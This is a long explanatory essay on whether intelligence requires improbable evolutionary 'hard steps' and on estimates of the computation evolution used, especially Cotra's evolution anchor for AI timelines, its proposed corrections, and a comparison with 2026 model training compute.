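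When the evidence fits long and extremely long waits equally well, the answer depends on what the researchers assumed beforehand. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated every order of magnitude as equally likely for the expected wait for each transition, from about five minutes (roughly the fastest that bacteria can divide) to 10¹⁹ years. Before considering any evidence, this assumption gives each transition a 39% chance of having an expected wait longer than the Earth's habitable life. They then calculated the probability that a planet like Earth had more than a 1% chance of completing all the transitions.

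| Transitions included | Before using the dates | After using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, complex cells and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% |
| Life, complex cells, sex and intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that intelligent life is probably exceptionally rare. They acknowledge that the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years is arbitrary and affects the result. If the transitions considered are those to life, complex cells and intelligence, they would have to lower the limit to about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth had better than a one-in-ten chance of producing intelligent life. They consider a limit that low unreasonable, because a transition might require many rare events to coincide.

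To show how long an improbable step could take, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a protein of 300 units that could fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes. A random search for the right shape would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Yet real proteins usually fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences that are guided towards the right shape. Before life existed, no such selection could help, so the example is a good reason to consider very long waits for the origin of life. It is a weaker reason for intelligence, which evolved in animals that were already under natural selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language may have needed a particular combination of genetic variants that were useless individually, but note that other researchers think it evolved gradually because each improvement was useful.

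The result also depends little on the evolution of intelligence. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues left intelligence out and kept only life, complex cells and sex, they still found just a 0.6% probability that the chance of success was better than 1%. On their assumptions, intelligent life would be very rare even if human intelligence could have evolved easily from early animals. An AI forecaster can therefore accept their conclusion about aliens without expecting AI to be any harder to build.

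Their model also shows why convergence is such strong evidence that a transition isn't extremely improbable. If a transition happens a second time, we multiply the likelihood by the chance of a second occurrence, 1 − exp(−τ/β), where τ is the time available and β is the expected wait. If crow-level intelligence had an expected wait of a trillion years, the chance of a further origin within 500 million years would be about 0.05%, so finding one would count against the trillion-year wait by up to 2,000 to one. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule it out as an astronomically rare transition. They would have to rule out crow-level intelligence too if its origins were separate, but we can't apply the same test to human-level intelligence because we have no second example of it.

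### Explaining the delay without hard steps

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps. They first question whether the candidate steps happened only once. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones. He also found that, of the groups that recently evolved one repeated innovation, between half and three-quarters had five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace. Four of the five popular candidates are more than 540 million years old, so earlier instances of them could have vanished.

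Other innovations may have arisen only once because the first occurrence prevented a second. For example, life probably started in an atmosphere without oxygen, and it could no longer start in the same way after photosynthesis added oxygen.

These explanations leave Carter's coincidence unsolved, because if every step was likely, it is unclear why humans took over 4 billion years to appear. Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us, but Mills and colleagues propose that the environment did. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 to 420 million years ago. Judging by the highest human settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. The Earth was therefore unsuitable for us for roughly the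 first 91% of its history.

Carter had already suspected in his 2007 paper that the rise of oxygen was itself a result of hard steps. Sexual reproduction, for example, may have led to more varied organisms whose remains buried carbon, which left more oxygen in the air. If so, oxygen arrived late because life took a long time to pass the hard steps. Mills and colleagues reply that, in some models, oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that if the rise was improbable, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological, and they say they have not falsified Carter's model.

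Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels were high enough, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. Faster transitions became more probable, but the researchers still found a probability of over 60% that the chance of success was below one in a trillion. That figure depends on the same assumption about very long waits, so it is not a strong reply to Mills and colleagues.

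Future telescopes may help to decide between the two views. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, but rare if photosynthesis was a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarf stars are unsuitable for complex life. These stars last about a trillion years, which would leave far more time for hard steps, so if their planets were habitable, most observers should live near red dwarfs, but we don't.

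The environmental explanation is encouraging for AI. If animals like us became possible only 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion years, we arrived in the first 27% of the window. With two hard steps inside that window, the chance of arriving so early would be about 7%, and with three it would be about 2%. The later the window opened, the less likely it is that several hard steps separate early land animals from humans. But some hard steps in the evolution of nervous systems could have happened earlier, in the sea, where animals can live with much less oxygen.

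### The fossil record of brain size

If intelligence evolves easily given enough time, brains should tend to grow. Harry Jerison measured fossil skulls and compared species by their encephalisation quotient, which is brain weight divided by a power of body weight, scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. The astronomer Frank Drake saw a steady increase in relative brain size in the fossil record and thought that mass extinctions sped it up because cleverer animals were more likely to survive.

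Lineweaver argues that human-like intelligence is not a convergent feature of evolution. Besides his point about selecting our own lineage, which the previous section illustrated with elephants' noses, he objects that Jerison's chart uses one line for a single species, such as humans, and another for thousands of species whose brains barely changed. If each species had its own line, most would be flat.

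Quotients did rise outside our lineage, however. On Lineweaver's figures, the last common ancestor of birds and humans had a quotient below 0.1, and birds now score about 0.8. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, considers the evidence for a worldwide trend weak, because the trend has many exceptions and could result from random drift. If the earliest brains were about as small as a brain can be, random changes would produce some larger ones over time without any general pressure towards intelligence.

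Relative brain size has increased in both birds and mammals since the mass extinction about 66 million years ago, so the two increases may not be independent. But the extinction explains only the timing of the growth. Both groups must already have had brains that could grow, and if that potential was hard to evolve, they probably inherited it from their common ancestor over 300 million years ago. In that case, neither lineage had to pass a hard step of its own to get a large brain. The same argument applies to octopuses, whose common ancestor with birds and mammals is even older.

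Lineweaver's best evidence concerns human-like intelligence specifically. He argues that if such intelligence were generally useful, animals on separate continents should have evolved it independently, as they have many other traits. Australia and South America were isolated for tens of millions of years, but neither produced a technological species, and humans arrived too recently to explain the absence. This is evidence that mammals do not quickly evolve human-like intelligence, although two continents are a small sample.

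### Whether selection usually works against human-like intelligence

Arold proposes that human-like intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve but usually bad for the animals that have it. He first argues that the biological obstacles are too small to explain why only humans have it. When researchers gave mice a more human-like pattern of activity in *Pax-6*, a gene that helps build the brain, the developing cortex gained extra cells of the kind that produce neurons in primates. A large brain needs a lot of energy, but so does powered flight, which evolved several times. Some dinosaurs walked on two legs and had grasping hands. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human relative, made tools as advanced as those of species with brains three times the size.

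This evidence shows that many of the ingredients are common, but not that they often occur together. Arold admits that nobody can yet calculate the chance of one species having them all. *Homo floresiensis* is also a poor test of how easily intelligence evolves, because it belonged to our own genus and may have inherited its abilities from larger-brained ancestors.

He then suggests several ways greater intelligence could harm a species. Capuchin monkeys are clever and highly social, but fights with other capuchins are their leading cause of death. Some genes that help build complex brains also raise the risk of mental illness or neurological disease. On islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to open shellfish so effectively that they deplete their food supply, which could eventually make the tools useless. Arold speculates that early humans escaped such problems because their brains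 grew quickly while they were living at very low densities, around ten people per 100 square kilometres.

These examples are suggestive, but none shows selection reducing intelligence in any lineage. Capuchins are still clever despite the violence, and humans spread across almost the whole world, which would be surprising if their intelligence were normally a disadvantage. Still, Arold's proposal explains how a trait could be rare without being hard to produce. If he is right, the lack of other human-like species is poor evidence that AI will be hard to build, because engineers can keep selecting for intelligence in conditions where natural selection would stop.

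## Estimates of the computation that evolution used

If engineers can keep selecting for intelligence where natural selection would stop, they could build AI by rerunning evolution on computers. Several forecasters have estimated how much computation this would take by adding up the activity of all the nervous systems that have ever existed. The two best-known estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom and from Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Shulman and Bostrom calculated a rate, in FLOP/s, and Cotra calculated a total, in FLOP, so we have to convert one before comparing them.

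### Shulman and Bostrom's rate

An evolutionary algorithm varies a set of designs, tests them and keeps the best. Testing usually takes the most computation. Testing for intelligence would probably require simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of organisms. They leave out the world's roughly 10^30 bacteria and similar cells because they think the insights needed to build AI are in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

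Their calculation has four steps:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, they have 10^24 in total. This is deliberately high, because most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. All other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25 neurons.
3. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must run a billion times faster than life, which is like simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed.
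4. Multiplying by the cost of simulating one neuron gives the speed of the computer.

The last step causes most of the uncertainty, because nobody knows how much detail the simulation needs.

| How the program models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total over the year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups at a time | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| One by one, very simply | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
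| With realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| With many separate parts per neuron | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end is consistent with their inputs, but the lower end seems to be a mistake, since even the least computationally demanding neuron model they mention would require 10^34 FLOP/s. A computer running at 10^31 FLOP/s could perform only one operation per neuron every 17 minutes of simulated time.

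The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of progress at the existing rate would not be enough. They compared the requirement with the 10^16 FLOP/s of Japan's K computer and noted that ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would become 10^15 times faster in a century, just enough to reach the lower end of the printed range. It would take about 120 years to reach the lower end of the corrected range, 10^34, and nearly 190 to reach the upper end, 10^44.

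### Cotra's total

Cotra starts from nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she takes 10^21 as typical. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so she assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Together the worms perform

10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s

Humans now perform nearly as much, since seven billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24. But there were very few humans until recently, while tiny animals have probably always been abundant. Cotra therefore treats 10^25 FLOP/s as the average since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10^16 seconds, and so

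10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP

Elsewhere in the same passage she refers to a billion years, which is 3 × 10^16 seconds and would give 3 × 10^41 FLOP, but the difference doesn't matter in an estimate this rough.

The number 10^25 appears in both calculations by coincidence, since Shulman and Bostrom's figure is a number of neurons and Cotra's is a rate of computation. When both results are converted to totals, Cotra's is close to the lowest in the table above. If the neurons must be simulated in detail, the total could be ten billion times larger. Cotra says she did not investigate these inputs very thoroughly and more research could easily improve them.

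### How Cotra used the figure

Cotra wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with only the algorithms of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but there are several ways to estimate how much computation it took to produce the brain. Cotra used six of these "biological anchors" and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

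| Anchor | What training would require | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Somewhat more computation than one human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learning from tasks that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network learning from tasks that last hours or days | 30% |
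| Neural network, long horizon | The same network learning from tasks that last months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs when it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds. Cotra raised the central estimate to 10^27, partly because AI models learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She still considered this anchor unlikely because AI companies could already have afforded to train a model on that scale and would have made a lot of money if it had worked.

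The neural-network anchors use a formula:

training compute = computation per second × seconds per example × number of examples

"Seconds" here means seconds of experience at human speed. Cotra assumed that the model would use about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her estimate for the brain, and that larger networks would need more training examples. In round numbers, 10^15 examples lasting one second each would take 10^31 FLOP. If the model had to act for a year before receiving feedback on its performance, each example would last about 3 × 10^7 seconds, and training would take 3 × 10^38 FLOP. These results are close to Cotra's medians for short and long horizons, and her median for the medium horizon was 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

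The evolution anchor is therefore not far above the highest neural-network anchor, and Cotra thought the two rested on a similar assumption. Developers may have to select for the ability to learn new skills as people do over many long trials, as evolution did. The evolution anchor adds the pessimistic assumption that human-designed methods need at least as much computation to do this as natural selection did.

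The report turns these amounts into dates by projecting when someone could afford them. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, the projection depends on three trends, which are better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. For the evolution anchor, the forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, down to a minimum of about 10^36 FLOP. AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP and a million dollars to train. At that price, the starting requirement of 10^41 FLOP would cost 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's economic output.

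Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* gives the overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra put her own median at 2050 and moved it to 2040 two years later. Alexander's later *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes even the original date as now implausibly late.

The evolution anchor had little influence on that median. The top four rows of the table, which require less computation, add up to 65%, so the median would stay about the same if the evolution anchor were a million times higher. Cotra used the anchor mainly as a rough upper bound. She thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and said she could not see how anyone would defend a probability of 50% or lower. In the remaining cases, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

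The evolution anchor, which serves as the upper bound, has a weight of 10% and implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, so it contributes about five percentage points to the near-80% total. The corrections below could remove those five points or add up to five more, so they could not change the forecast much unless they also changed the weights. They matter more to people who doubt the other anchors but trust this one because evolution is known to have produced intelligence.

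Cotra said in a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the model's estimate of the required computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 10²².

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Neurons fire in response to their surroundings, so a program that reruns evolution has to simulate those surroundings too. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, compares this with training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the neural network. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the neurons.

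Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. At the low end, he estimated that the video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. At the high end, a planned supercomputer for weather forecasting would run at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s but would simulate only the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* calculates how much computation such worlds would add. It puts a billion years of Minecraft at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a billion years on a machine that had simulated the global atmosphere at about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Either would add less than a billionth of one percent to 10^41 FLOP.

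These figures are reassuring only if all the animals can share one world that takes little computation to simulate. Minecraft calculates what one player sees, whereas Cotra's estimate includes 10^21 worms, each sensing its own surroundings. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as one game of Minecraft, the surroundings would require 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, fifty million times as much as the worms' nervous systems, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

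Simulating the surroundings of larger animals takes much less computation relative to simulating their brains. Dividing 10^25 FLOP/s among ten billion human-sized animals gives each 10^15 FLOP/s, enough to generate nearly photorealistic surroundings in real time. The computation required therefore depends mostly on whether the program has to include the early, wormlike stages with their full historical populations, which engineers would have little reason to do. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. A designed world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and might test an animal's ability in far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime.

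The forecaster Misha Yagudin told Sempere that he expected AI to need less computation than evolution anyway, and that the objection's importance depends on how much computation it adds. An extra 10% would be negligible next to the model's other errors, but an extra factor of 10^10 would be disastrous for the model. Sempere broadly agreed, and suggested that most readers should change their views on AI timelines by 0.1% to 10%. One reply to Sempere pointed out that the other anchors are less affected because they assume training environments like today's, such as stored text and simple games.

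The most extreme version requires simulating every molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger who started with ten billion people of 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to include other life and the environment, and assumed one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. The factor of a million is arbitrary, and one FLOP is probably far too little to simulate an atom for a second. But engineers probably wouldn't need this much detail to evolve a mind, since most of what the atoms in an animal do has nothing to do with intelligence.

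### Limits from energy

Energy provides a different way to check the estimate. All computation uses energy, and we know how much the Earth receives from the Sun. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt report, put the Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules a year. According to Landauer's principle, a rule of physics, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

E = kT ln 2

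where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, this is about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the Earth's energy could in theory erase 10^47 bits a year.

Erdil then made four reductions:

- Evolution probably needed 100 to 1,000 erasures for each FLOP.
- Real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times as much energy as Landauer's minimum.
- Only one part in 100 to 1,000 of the energy contributed to evolution.
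- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 degrees above absolute zero.

Together these reduce the number by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's figure. The full range of his reductions gives totals from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this limit. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth produces less computation than a joule used by a human brain, because most sunlight warms the planet or reflects into space. Assuming that all the energy produced computation as efficiently as a human does should therefore give an upper limit. They calculated 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the whole body's. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

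However, these limits don't seem to follow from the method as described. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Over a billion years the Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that efficiency would produce 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their figure of 6 × 10^40. To get the lower figure, we would have to assume that only a tiny fraction of the energy was available for computation, and the result would then depend on that assumption, so it would not be a firm upper limit. The energy argument is therefore not a good reason to lower Cotra's total.

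Ahuja and Schmidt also note that simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. An energy limit on the operations that the Earth's animals could have performed therefore may not apply to a computer reproducing what they did, which might need more operations.

### Unknown designs to search

A rerun of evolution also needs a set of possible brains to choose from. Jennifer Lin, in a review that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, argues that evolution searched a much larger and stranger set than AI researchers did in 2020. Brains contain many feedback loops and complicated patterns of connection, and their wiring changes during life. Training a standard neural network of the time changed only the strengths of its connections, not its structure. If none of the networks that developers search is capable of general intelligence, searching for longer won't find one that is.

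Lin suggests defining a set of designs that includes the human brain and estimating how much computation it would take to search through it. The computation needed to try every design in turn would be an upper limit. Neither she nor Ahuja and Schmidt give a figure, because nobody knows how to specify the set. She also points out that the simulated brains would need bodies, or at least senses and ways to act, before an environment could select among them.

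The correction certainly raises the estimate, but clever animals have varied brain layouts, which is some reason to think the correction is not enormous, unless the search lacks an essential feature of the neurons these animals all inherited.

### Selection wasted on other things

The largest correction goes the other way. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which it was inefficient at doing so. Much of it acted on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites. A cleverer animal could still be selected against if its brain used too much energy or took too long to mature, and in a dangerous environment it might die before it benefited from its ability to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, which a programmer could make the computer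 avoid.

Cotra adds that populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, since their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever worm may be eaten while a stupid one survives by luck, so selection needs many animals to favor a small advantage reliably. Engineers could test for the ability they want much more directly.

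Developers can also replace evolutionary search. They train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the network's errors, instead of making random changes and seeing which survive. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this reason that evolutionary algorithms are too inefficient to be a good guide. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

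Nobody has a good estimate of the total saving. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". On Cotra's figures, rerunning evolution would take 10^36 FLOP if the saving is five orders of magnitude and 10^16 if it is 25, which the K computer could perform in a second. No one believes that intelligence takes so little computation, so the largest savings cannot apply to an estimate as low as Cotra's, though they might apply to the highest of Shulman and Bostrom's estimates.

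Cotra left her central estimate at 10^41 even though she believed that engineers could use less computation, because she had also omitted some of the computation evolution used, such as that for evolving the cells that came before neurons. Simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might even take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called her decision "an easy fudge". It is reasonable for a rough upper bound, but it makes the anchor a poor estimate of the computation most likely to be needed.

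### If the Earth was lucky

Cotra's total covers one run of evolution, and because of selection effects we can't rule out that engineers would need many runs. The multiplier might equal the number of planets per success. The middle scenario in a model by Hanson and others has one expanding alien civilisation for every 10^20 planets, which would raise the requirement from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil estimated a much smaller correction, at most about six orders of magnitude. He relied on a point by the AI researcher John Schulman, that one long computation is far more useful than many short ones of the same total length. This follows from the formula for hard steps, in which the chance of completing n steps rises with the nth power of the time available, so a run that is N times longer is about N^n times as likely to succeed. To improve its chances by a factor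 of 10^20, a run needs to be about 2,000 times longer if there are six hard steps, and about five million times longer if there are three.

Even this assumes that all the hard steps happened in the part of evolution that engineers have to repeat. Erdil also argues that the abilities most relevant to general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years. Hard steps in Hanson's model are hundreds of millions of years apart on average, so probably none occurred in that period, and no correction would be needed. But the steps would be unevenly spaced, and the evolution anchor counts computation since the first neurons, not just over the last 10 million years.

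Convergence is better evidence that the multiplier is small, at least up to the level of crows and octopuses, though luck could still have played a role in a shared ancestor or in the final step to humans. Separate origins also mean that the same 10^41 FLOP produced intelligence several times, but dividing the estimate by three or four matters little when it is this uncertain.

| Correction | Effect on 10^41 FLOP |
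|---|---|
| One cheap world shared by all animals | almost none |
| A separate cheap world for every worm | up, to about 5 × 10^48 |
| Every molecule simulated | up, to 10^60 or more |
| Erdil's energy calculation | up, to 10^45 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's energy limits | down, to 2–6 × 10^40, though their inputs seem to give more |
| Unknown brain designs | up, by an unknown amount |
| Selection wasted on other traits | down, perhaps by 5 or 10 orders of magnitude, or more |
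| Luck | up, by 0 to 6 orders of magnitude |

We can't simply add these corrections together, because some are alternative ways to calculate the same total, and an engineer who avoids evolution's waste will also avoid much of the computation needed to simulate the environment. The correction for waste is probably the most important one for an engineer who doesn't copy nature closely.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method

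Some critics think that no correction can make the anchor useful. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues through partly imaginary conversations that forecasters have for decades made the mistake of predicting AI's arrival from biological quantities. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. He was nearly right about the supercomputers but wrong about AI. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the operations that evolution had used, got about 10^43, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's report repeats the mistake with different biological quantities.

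In his view, the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can't graph the second and know almost nothing about the third. Biology provides only one data point, from a process that works nothing like engineering.

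Yudkowsky illustrates this with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we know less about it.

He also thinks an estimate like 10^43 is more likely to be too high than too low. Rerunning evolution appeals to people because they can imagine doing it without understanding how minds work. As understanding improves, someone will find a method that needs less computation. He says that in 2006 he could not have predicted that this method would be gradient descent, but he could predict that there would be one.

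Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was meant to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. By the time developers have enough computation for a demanding method, they may well have used either that method or a more efficient one that nobody has thought of yet. If so, the possibility of more efficient methods doesn't undermine an upper bound, because they would only make the date earlier. He accepted that 10^43 is a poor median but could not see how it was irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

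Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI systems had improved steadily as they used more power, and had reached insect-like abilities when they used about as much power as an insect. It seemed to him that computation had roughly this relationship with ability but power didn't.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the point about upper bounds, and replied that a calculation gives an upper bound only if the method would work. He suspected that a scaled-up version of 2020's language models would not. This is a good objection to the neural-network anchors but a weaker one to the evolution anchor, because evolution did produce intelligence. A commenter on Karnofsky's post made the better objection to the evolution anchor when they said that we don't know how much detail a simulation would need. A bound that included all the detail that might matter would be so high that it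 would hardly limit when AI could arrive.

Much of the disagreement arises because the writers were trying to persuade different people. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and Karnofsky agreed that an upper bound gives someone with that view no reason to change their mind. Karnofsky was addressing people who thought transformative AI was so far off that they could ignore it. It is useful for them to learn that even an absurdly wasteful method has a fair chance of becoming affordable this century.

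### Checking the comparison against animals

Researchers can partly test whether computation predicts ability in both brains and machines. If it does, a network that uses as much computation as an insect's brain should be about as capable as an insect. Cotra said her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be only somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

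She also mentioned evidence that evolution's total is too high a standard. If evolution ran at 10^25 FLOP/s, it used as much computation in about a hundredth of a second as all of AlphaStar's training, so the anchor, read literally, would imply that AlphaStar was no more capable than the first animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point about GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, whose training took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution. Engineers had clearly found a way to produce at least some abilities with much less computation.

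Costa directly compared bees with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Both can learn to tell new kinds of image apart from a few examples, and Costa found that the classifiers needed about 1,000 times less computation than bees to perform about as well. If the same held for people, a model running at 10^12 FLOP/s could match a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 10,000 times less computation than Cotra assumed the model would need. Her neural-network anchors would then fall by about eight orders of magnitude, because a smaller model also needs fewer training examples.

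There are good reasons not to apply the factor of 1,000 so widely. A bee's brain also has to fly and navigate, while a classifier does one job, so counting the whole brain makes the bee look inefficient. Unlike the bees, the classifiers had learned from large collections of pictures before the test. Estimates of how much computation a brain performs are also very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a range for the human brain from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, so an error of 1,000 in the figure for bees would not be surprising.

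Jacob Cannell compared brains and artificial neural networks by how much computation each had used to learn. For an animal, this is roughly its brain's computing speed multiplied by the time it has been learning. By Cotra's estimates, a 32-year-old person has used 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4. This measure resembles the lifetime anchor, and it implies much shorter AI timelines than the evolution anchor because it leaves out the computation that produced the brain's initial design.

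Its main weakness is that it leaves out the computation that evolution used. Because of that computation, babies may be born prepared to recognise faces, learn language and expect solid objects to behave in certain ways. The amount of neural hardware also doesn't predict ability very closely, even among animals, as the comparison between ravens and chimpanzees showed.

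## What AI progress since 2020 shows about the evolutionary estimates

Cotra's anchors were guesses about how much computation it would take to train machines that did not yet exist. Developers have since trained many large models, so we can compare her guesses with the computation those models used.

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed some of its own in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included some of the most capable models of their time, and that some took far less compute. A reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could have used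 more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

### The gap between the anchors and real models

The evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP, which is 10^15 times Anthropic's figure. But Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, and today's algorithms get more out of each operation. A fair comparison needs effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms since a reference year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms improve. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single measure of capability, C. They then assumed that

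C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. This gave k = 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly improvement was exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

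At this rate, each operation becomes 6^6, or about 47,000, times as effective over six years. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is therefore roughly equivalent to one trained with 5 × 10^30 FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | FLOP required with 2020 algorithms | Compared with 5 × 10^30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^27 | passed, by a factor of about 5,000 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2 times higher |
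| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | about 6,000 times higher |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10^38 | about 60 million times higher |
| Evolution | 10^41 | about 20 billion times higher |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different values of k, and Ho and colleagues put the yearly improvement between 1 and 50 times. At 50 times a year, the evolution anchor would be only about 60,000 times the compute of current models, while with no improvement it would be 10^15 times. The method also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. This means no single multiplier can exactly convert 2026 compute into 2020 compute.

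Models well below the evolution anchor can already do some very difficult intellectual work. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that he expected to be beyond them. The task was to find a formula for how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a level of precision called nine loops. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes how Claude succeeded within a month. In the same month, Quanta Magazine reported that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

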